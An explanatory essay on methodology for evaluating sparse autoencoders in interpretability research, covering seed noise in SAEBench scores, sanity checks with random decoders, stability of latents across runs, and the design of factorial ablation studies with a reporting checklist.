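| Test | Average score | $s$ | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
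| SCR, ten latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The most precise test, sae-probes, is a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

These thresholds are too low for comparing methods, because they leave out the variation between training runs. To measure that, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds and scored it at nine points during training. He then split the variation in each score by source:

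| Test | Variant | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, ten latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The last column mixes noise with real improvement during training, so it makes a score like squared error look worse than it is. For single-latent sparse probing, though, the seed matters about 14 times as much as the variant. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit had a variant share above 20%, the level Chanin treats as reliable evidence of a difference. These were four basic measures (including squared error and the share of living latents), sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL.

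For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would do the same 38% of the time, or for about 13 scores. Another nine scores had the same winner for every seed, which is more informative because chance alone would give about two. But the winner differed between these scores. Sampling one nested size per step always won on squared error, while sampling two always won on sae-probes with five latents.

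The tests did better on SAEs that differed more. When Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.44, against 0.08 for the four similar variants. So SAEBench can separate very different SAEs, but most of its tests can't reliably rank the small modifications that many papers propose.

### Which scores track the true features?

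A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, by adapting three of the tests to synthetic data. He ranked 35 SAEs by test score and by how closely their decoder directions matched the true features, then correlated the two rankings:

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
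| TPP (10, 100, 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing performs fairly well here, although with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, which makes good ones hard to tell apart. SCR performs badly. Even with ten latents deleted, where its correlation is positive, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the test deleted 500 latents. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

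This weakens the case for Matryoshka on SAEBench, since SCR and TPP are two of its five wins, but doesn't remove it. Karvonen and colleagues deleted 20 latents, fewer than the numbers at which SCR does worst, and Matryoshka also won on absorption and RAVEL. Its good feature recovery on synthetic data, despite poor reconstruction, also supports the case.

In another check, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but contributed the wrong direction. Sparse probing with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so a higher score on either is not evidence that a method has learned better decoder directions.

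### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE can score when part of it is frozen or constrained. They trained a normal SAE and three restricted versions with the same data order and hyperparameters. The first has a decoder fixed at random directions. The second has a fixed random encoder, so only its thresholds and decoder learn. In the third, decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

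The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Language model | SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| | Decoder near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| | Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| | Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
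| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| | Decoder near random start | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Decoder fixed | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Encoder fixed | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close. On Gemma, the SAE with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good benchmark scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs.

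I think "nearly random" undersells the third kind, however, and the reason is geometric.

 A decoder direction $d$ that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training can therefore give $d$ a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it initially had nothing to do with. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, which is right, but 0.6 is already a lot of learning.

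The SAE with a fixed decoder is the stricter test, and it does much worse on variance explained and, on Gemma, on RAVEL. It stays within three points of the trained SAE on Gemma's probing test, but probing uses only the encoder, which was trained. When Chanin randomised both halves of an SAE and matched its L0, five-latent probing fell from 0.858 to 0.744 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.291. The tests evidently distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but they are less able to distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly trained one. Two published variants probably differ by less than a fully trained SAE and a partly trained one do.

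Variance explained separated the trained SAEs from the crippled ones in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' statistical comparisons, while single-latent probing did so in 21 and RAVEL in 20. But an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, as they show on synthetic data. With 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds of SAE they tested explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%.

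SAE rankings differ between research groups, even on the same benchmark. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were the worst of four kinds at recovering features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, found them the best of five. The two groups used different training settings, sparsity levels and measures of recovery, any of which could explain the disagreement.

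### What a gain of one or two points means

On Llama 3 8B, keeping the decoder near its random start lowered variance explained by 10.6 points but single-latent probing accuracy by only 1.4 points. The probing scores had standard deviations of 3.9 and 4.6 points across seeds, so a gap of 1.4 points is well within the variation across seeds.

Suppose a paper reports that its new method gains two points on this test, based on one training run per method. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across seeds. If that is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $2.6 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.7$ points, and two equally good methods would differ by more than two points in roughly three out of five comparisons. The 2.6 is a rough estimate from three seeds, but it would have to be several times too high for the reported gain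 to be good evidence of a real improvement.

By this standard, BeFOND's lead of 1.5 points over Gemma Scope in single-latent probing is weak evidence unless it recurs across several runs. The 14.6-point gain from cosine scoring is far too large to be seed noise.

More seeds could show that a two-point gain is real, but not that the latents are better, because an SAE with a mostly random decoder can come just as close to the higher score. The standard deviation of variance explained across seeds was 0.1 points or less for the fully trained SAEs, so a one-point gain in that metric is almost certainly real, but it may have nothing to do with finding the right features.

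### Do two runs learn the same latents?

The seed also affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired latents with similar decoder directions. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% had a counterpart in the other run. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. If one method finds a latent for some concept and another doesn't, the difference may therefore be due to the seeds rather than the methods.

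The 30% figure varies with sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. Two methods could therefore differ greatly in stability just because their L0s differ.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that papers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. One advantage of this metric is that SAEs with random decoders can't do well on it. Even if two nearly random decoders both learned the same direction $u$ as far as their constraint allows, their directions would have a cosine similarity of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, below the usual cutoff of 0.7. But agreement isn't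 proof of quality. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, and that doesn't show that it has found a model's concepts.

Similar directions also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from an image model, then separately removed the contribution of its match from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

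### Common features and the long tail

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that unstable latents are compatible with a fixed set of true features. Their theory assumes that each activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed list. An SAE with fewer latents than there are atoms should then recover the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the $i$-th most common atom is active, their theorem guarantees that a near-optimal SAE with $m$ latents and suitable sparsity recovers every atom for which

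$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe, in other words, if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary.

This guarantee can be weak. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the theorem covers atoms up to about $i = \sqrt{m/C}$. With $C = 1$, that is 100 atoms for an SAE with 10,000 latents. Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

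The main tests of the theory compared SAEs of different widths and SAEs trained on different data, using two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, while principal components shared at most 15%.

In their appendix, they compare runs that differed only in seed: 91.8% of directions matched at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The percentage falls with width, but the number of matched directions rises, from about 470 to 3,560 to 17,900. Similarly, the 30% of 131,000 latents that Paulo and Belrose found to be shared could be a stable core of about 39,000, with the rest forming a long tail that varies from run to run. This reading is plausible, but the models are too different to support a stronger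 claim. Because the percentage falls with width, using it to compare SAEs of unequal width would penalise the wider one, even if it had found more stable features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also finds that the stable latents carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises the same research as showing that the unstable latents cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds, which suggests that different seeds produce different axes for the same space.

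In several of Delisle and Tan's models, massive activations reversed this pattern, so the most important latents recurred less often than the rest. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the input, the ten most important latents recurred 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as the average latent. Whether a study finds that important latents are the most or the least reproducible can therefore depend on one preprocessing step.

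## How to design a controlled comparison

To credit a result to one part of a method, researchers have to train SAEs that differ only in that part. They can remove one part at a time from the new method, add the parts one after another to the old method, swap a single part between two methods, or train every combination. The first three kinds of ablation studies need fewer training runs, but they can lead to wrong conclusions when parts interact.

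Take an invented method with three new parts: TopK in place of ReLU, an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and an encoder that starts parallel to the decoder. Either of the last two prevents dead latents by itself. These are the reconstruction errors at equal width and L0:

| | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy for dead latents | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Auxiliary loss only | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Parallel start only | 0.24 | 0.20 |
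| Both | 0.24 | 0.20 |

### Removing one part at a time

The complete new method has an error of 0.20. Removing only the auxiliary loss or only the parallel start leaves the error at 0.20, while going back to ReLU raises it to 0.24. Removing both the auxiliary loss and the parallel start would cause most latents to die and raise the error to 0.29, almost as high as the old method's. Someone who ran only the first three tests would miss this and conclude that the activation function matters but the auxiliary loss and parallel start don't.

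Removing parts one at a time overstates their combined contribution when they work only together, as Yin and colleagues' learned activation function and new penalty did. Removing either one loses nearly all of the improvement, so the two losses add up to almost twice the total improvement.

Removing a component can also change other properties of the model, such as its sparsity. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gated SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive, so that one latent can cover two opposite features. Without the auxiliary loss that trains the gate, 98% of the latents died and L0 stayed near 2 at every penalty tried. This shows that the method can't train without the loss. But the comparison was supposed to be at an L0 of 64, which the version without the loss never reached, so it doesn't measure how much the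 loss contributes at that sparsity.

Their study also tested whether to reset the thresholds of a dead latent's gate when training restarts that latent. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, the resets made no measurable difference. On the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, none of the SAEs with resets collapsed, while every configuration without them collapsed in at least some runs. An ablation on Pythia alone would have given no reason to keep the resets.

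### Adding parts in sequence

The second kind of study starts from the old method and adds the new parts in sequence until it reaches the new method. The gains from the steps always add up to the full improvement, but each part's share depends on when it is added. In the invented example, the auxiliary loss lowers the error by 0.06 if it is added first, but doesn't lower it at all if the parallel start is already in place. Bello and colleagues improved their ResNet's training before its architecture, so training's share of the total gain, almost three quarters, applies to that order.

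The same difficulty arises outside machine learning. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with financial forecasts that change between two runs because several inputs changed. Switching the inputs one at a time, in any order, divides the difference exactly among them, but each input's share generally depends on the order.

One solution is to average over all orders. This gives the **Shapley value**, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. If $v(S)$ is the improvement from adding the set of parts $S$ to the old method, then part $i$ receives

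$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(S_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi}) \,\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of parts, $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, and $S_i^{\pi}$ contains the parts that come before $i$ in that order. TopK, for example, lowers the error by 0.04 in the four orders where at least one remedy comes before it, and by 0.01 in the two orders where it comes first. Its Shapley value is (4 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.01)/6 = 0.03.

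| Part | Removed from the new method | Added in the order loss, start, TopK | Added in the order TopK, start, loss | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Parallel start | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| TopK | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four properties that, together, only this average satisfies. The shares add up to the total, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and two components that always contribute equally get equal shares. When a score is the sum of two other scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares for those two scores. With only two components, a component's Shapley value is the average of its two possible effects, as in the earlier 2-by-2 example.

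Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they are a poor guide to what to do next. The auxiliary loss gets 0.035 here, yet removing it from the finished method doesn't lower the score. The averages also don't show that the two remedies can substitute for each other, which is probably the most useful thing to know about this method. So a paper that reports Shapley values should also print the underlying scores, which will be available because an exact calculation needs the score of every combination. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to the settings of a training run, and uses all subsets of the changed settings instead of a single path to capture interactions.

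### Swapping one part between methods

A swap study builds a hybrid of two methods. Wieciech and colleagues made one from their own SAE and AbsTopK, which keeps the k latents with the largest absolute scores. The hybrid selects latents as AbsTopK does but computes their strength as the sign-aware SAE does. These are the results on Pythia-1B's MLP output at an L0 of 64:

| | Selection of latents | Strength of latents | Variance explained | Dead latents |
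|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsTopK | k largest | Its own | 66.6% | 0.0% |
| Hybrid | k largest | Gated | 72.4% | 41.4% |
| Sign-aware Gated | Learned gate | Gated | 74.1% | 0.8% |

The first step adds the gated strength and gains 5.8 points, but it also changes the encoder. AbsTopK has its own encoder, whereas the other two compute each latent's score from its decoder direction. The second step adds the learned gate and gains another 1.7 points, but it also adds the training losses that go with the gate. Wieciech and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid only "partially disentangles" the encoder question, and they ask readers to treat their main tables as comparisons of complete recipes.

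The fourth combination, a learned gate with AbsTopK's own encoder and strengths, is missing, so we can't tell whether the learned gate would have made the same 1.7-point difference there. The dead latents are a reason to doubt it. Both complete methods have almost none, while the hybrid has 41%, so the parts evidently interact. The hybrid may also just need a different remedy for dead latents. New combinations often start at a disadvantage because no one has spent months tuning a training recipe for them.

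### Training every combination

A **factorial design** trains every combination of the parts, so it measures each part's effect in every setting of the others. The chess and Othello experiment with two activation functions and two penalties used this design. *SPARC* (2025), which aligns SAE latents across different models, tests two rules for selecting latents, each with and without a cross-reconstruction loss, and repeats all four combinations on two datasets.

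The sign-aware study shows how, without a controlled comparison, a difference in training can look like an effect of SAE size. On SmolLM3's residual stream, the SAE with 32,768 latents often collapsed and the one with 16,384 never did. However, only the smaller one had threshold resets, and its thresholds started at 0.001 instead of 0.5. Wieciech and colleagues checked their earlier runs and found that 8 of 16 small SAEs without resets had collapsed even with the lower starting value. Width therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the resets are the likelier one. Testing every combination of width, starting value and resets would take eight configurations, which they leave for future work.

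Five parts with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A **half-fraction** design requires training only 16 of them. It labels the two versions of each part +1 and −1 and keeps the combinations whose five labels multiply to +1. Each version of a part appears in 8 of the 16 combinations, and each pairing of versions from two different parts appears in 4. The 16 scores are just enough to separately estimate an overall average, five main effects (each part's average effect) and ten pairwise interactions.

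This design works only if three-way and four-way interactions are negligible, but they may not be. Within these 16 runs, a part's main effect can't be distinguished from the four-way interaction of the other parts, and an interaction between two parts can't be distinguished from the three-way interaction of the other three. In the invented example, the two remedies overlap by 0.06 with ReLU (each lowers the error by 0.06, and so do both together) but by 0.09 with TopK. That difference of 0.03 is a three-way interaction, and if the method had two more parts, anyone analyzing a half-fraction study would mistake it for an interaction between those two. Researchers who suspect such interactions can train the other 16 combinations afterwards.

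### From a question to a list of factors

The design depends on the question, so the question should be settled first. Choosing between two existing SAEs requires only a package comparison. Testing whether TopK beats ReLU under a fixed recipe requires estimating one component effect. Testing whether TopK's advantage depends on the auxiliary loss requires at least four combinations, with TopK and ReLU each trained with and without that loss.

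The next step is to list every difference between the methods, including those that seem too small to matter. The list should cover data and filtering, input scaling, initialisation, schedules, every loss term, decoder constraints, remedies for dead latents and any conversion after training. Comparing the two configuration files line by line is safer than working from memory. In the sign-aware study, for instance, the new SAE's thresholds stayed frozen for the first 40,000 or 80,000 steps, while the Gated baseline had a warm-up of 2,000 steps.

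Researchers can then make each difference a factor in the experiment, set it to the same value in every arm (version under comparison), or tune it separately for each arm. Naihin and Stambler kept nearly everything the same except the encoder's score, which makes their claim easy to state. If some differences have to stay, researchers can say so in the paper. Vafaii and colleagues do this for one of their tests of remedies for dead latents, which they describe as a comparison of "complete recipes with different target sparsities".

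### Equal tuning budgets

An arm that has had more tuning will usually score better, whatever its architecture. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make this visible. Suppose researchers try settings at random and keep the best. For each number of trials $n$, they can estimate the best score they should expect:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \,\big[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big]$$

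Here $V$ is the score of one random trial, and $\hat{P}$ comes from the trials already run, so the estimate needs no extra training. Plotting it against $n$ shows which method does better at each budget.

Which method performs best can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues gave two text classifiers 50 random hyperparameter trials each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected accuracy with up to about ten trials, and a convolutional neural network had the higher one after that. In a comparison of three ways to represent words, a different one did best at each of three budgets: under two hours, about a day and ten days.

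Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that the estimate is biased low and derived an unbiased one. For example, if three trials explained 70%, 74% and 80% of the variance, the original formula gives 76.9% as the expected best of two, because it allows for picking the same trial twice. Averaging the better score over the three distinct pairs gives 78%. The correction matters most when $n$ is close to the number of trials run.

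The sign-aware SAE shows how much one tuned setting can contribute. Wieciech and colleagues chose the starting value of its thresholds separately for each location in each model. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, the SAE explained 74.1% of the variance with their chosen value of 0.1 and 71.5% with the software's default of 0.001. The Gated baseline explained 71.1%. Most of the lead in this case therefore depends on a setting that the Gated SAE doesn't have, but I wouldn't conclude that tuning explains all of it.

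A sign-aware SAE still explained 1.3 points more than a Gated SAE of the same width on SmolLM3's MLP output, where the default was kept.

Giving two methods the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge and colleagues point out that the methods have different settings to search, and that years of experience may already have narrowed the search for the older one. Unequal budgets are less of a problem when the method with the smaller budget wins, because giving it more trials wouldn't reverse the result. Someone proposing a new SAE can therefore strengthen their case by giving the baseline more tuning trials than the new SAE.

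Tuning and final scoring should use different runs. If eight settings are equally good and differ only by seed noise, the best of the eight scores will be about 1.4 standard deviations above their true average. Retraining the chosen setting from fresh seeds removes this upward bias.

### Sparsity levels, seeds and cost

Each arm should reach the same L0 levels, if necessary with a controller like the one in SynthSAEBench. Three levels are about the minimum for seeing whether two curves cross. Papers should show the whole curve and report the L0 measured after any conversion instead of the target L0.

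The number of seeds depends on how small a gap matters. If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the true gap between two arms, each arm needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. A gap equal to the standard deviation takes about 16 seeds per arm. For single-latent probing, where the standard deviation was 2.6 points in one experiment, a two-point gap takes about 27. With five seeds, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about two standard deviations.

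Seeds control different things in different papers. In their crosscoder experiments, Delisle and Tan used three seeds for the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. In Li's experiments, one seed sets both the initial weights and the token order. The spread across Delisle and Tan's seeds leaves out variation from data order, so it may understate how much results vary between training runs.

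The table below compares the designs for five parts, three L0 levels and five seeds. The last column assumes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE, the time Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for their synthetic benchmark.

| Design | Configurations | Training runs | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one part at a time | 6 | 90 | 23–30 |
| Half fraction | 16 | 240 | 60–80 |
| All combinations | 32 | 480 | 120–160 |

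Factorial designs are less wasteful than the table makes them look, because every run helps to measure all five parts. In a remove-one study, a run without the auxiliary loss, for example, helps to measure only that loss. A half fraction with two seeds per configuration has 32 runs at each L0, and 16 of them contain each version of each part. This gives roughly the precision of a remove-one study with 16 seeds per arm, but takes 96 runs over three L0 levels instead of 288.

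Interactions are harder to measure than main effects because each is a difference between two differences. The standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size as a main effect takes about four times as many runs. A half fraction also tests 15 effects at once. At the 5% level, an average of 0.75 effects would look significant by chance if none were real, so researchers should name the effects they care about in advance.

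### Several metrics and several models

Researchers should also choose the main metric in advance, since with eight metrics they can usually find one on which their method wins. They should still report the others, along with the score of an SAE that has frozen or nearly random parts. If that SAE scores within a point of both arms, a one-point gap between the arms is hard to interpret.

Testing one model or layer is seldom enough. Wieciech and colleagues compared sign-aware and Gated SAEs of equal width at three locations in two models. In the two models, the sign-aware SAE explained 1.7 and 1.3 points more variance on MLP outputs, 0.8 and 0.6 points less on attention outputs, and nearly the same amount on the residual stream. A test at only one location could therefore have favored either SAE or shown almost no difference.

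Readers also need the configurations. The submitted version of the sign-aware paper left out the starting thresholds and the reset setting for each location, so its readers had little reason to suspect that anything except width made the larger SAE collapse. Omissions like this are common. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported the number of search trials and 8% the ranges searched.

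### Three objections

**Parts that can't work separately should count as one factor**, and the paper's claim should then be about the pair. For example, a gate without the loss that trains it is not a useful test of the gate. The cosine-scored SAE has a similar pair of parts, because its score requires scaling both the input and the encoder directions to length one. When Naihin and Stambler scaled only the input, 93% of the latents died in one test. If a combination makes sense but fails to train, the table should include that result.

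**Full tuning takes too much compute.** Tuning all 16 configurations of a half fraction with eight trials each adds 128 runs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call even repeating seeds on language models "often infeasibly expensive". They suggest developing methods on synthetic data and then validating the promising ones on language models. Ablation studies could likewise run the full design on synthetic data or a small model and retest only the largest effects at full scale. This could miss a part that matters only at full scale, just as the threshold resets mattered only on one model's residual stream. Training many SAEs on one stored set of activations, as Wieciech and colleagues did, also saves compute because the language model runs only once. Their whole project, including failed runs, took about 4,000 hours on mid-range A10G chips. A group without the compute for any of this can still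 publish a package comparison, labeled as such.

A shared training recipe favours the method it was tuned for, but the direction of this bias is often known. Naihin and Stambler took their recipe from standard BatchTopK SAEs, so it more likely hurt their cosine-scored SAE than helped it, and the cosine SAE still won on probing. A win for the method the recipe was tuned for is much weaker evidence that the method is better. The remedy is to tune a recipe for each method and train both methods with both recipes, as Wightman and colleagues did for image classifiers. If the winner changes with the recipe, any claim that one method is better should specify the recipe.

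### A reporting checklist

- The claim, stated as a package comparison, a component effect or an interaction, with the recipe it applies to
- Every difference between the arms, including the ones left uncontrolled
- For each arm, the settings searched, their ranges, the number of trials and the rule for picking the best
- Width, share of dead latents and measured L0
- Full curves against L0, with failed runs included
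- The number of seeds, what each seed controls and the spread between them
- The main metric, chosen in advance, and the score of a partly random SAE on it
- Results for every model and layer tested
- Code and the exact configuration of every run
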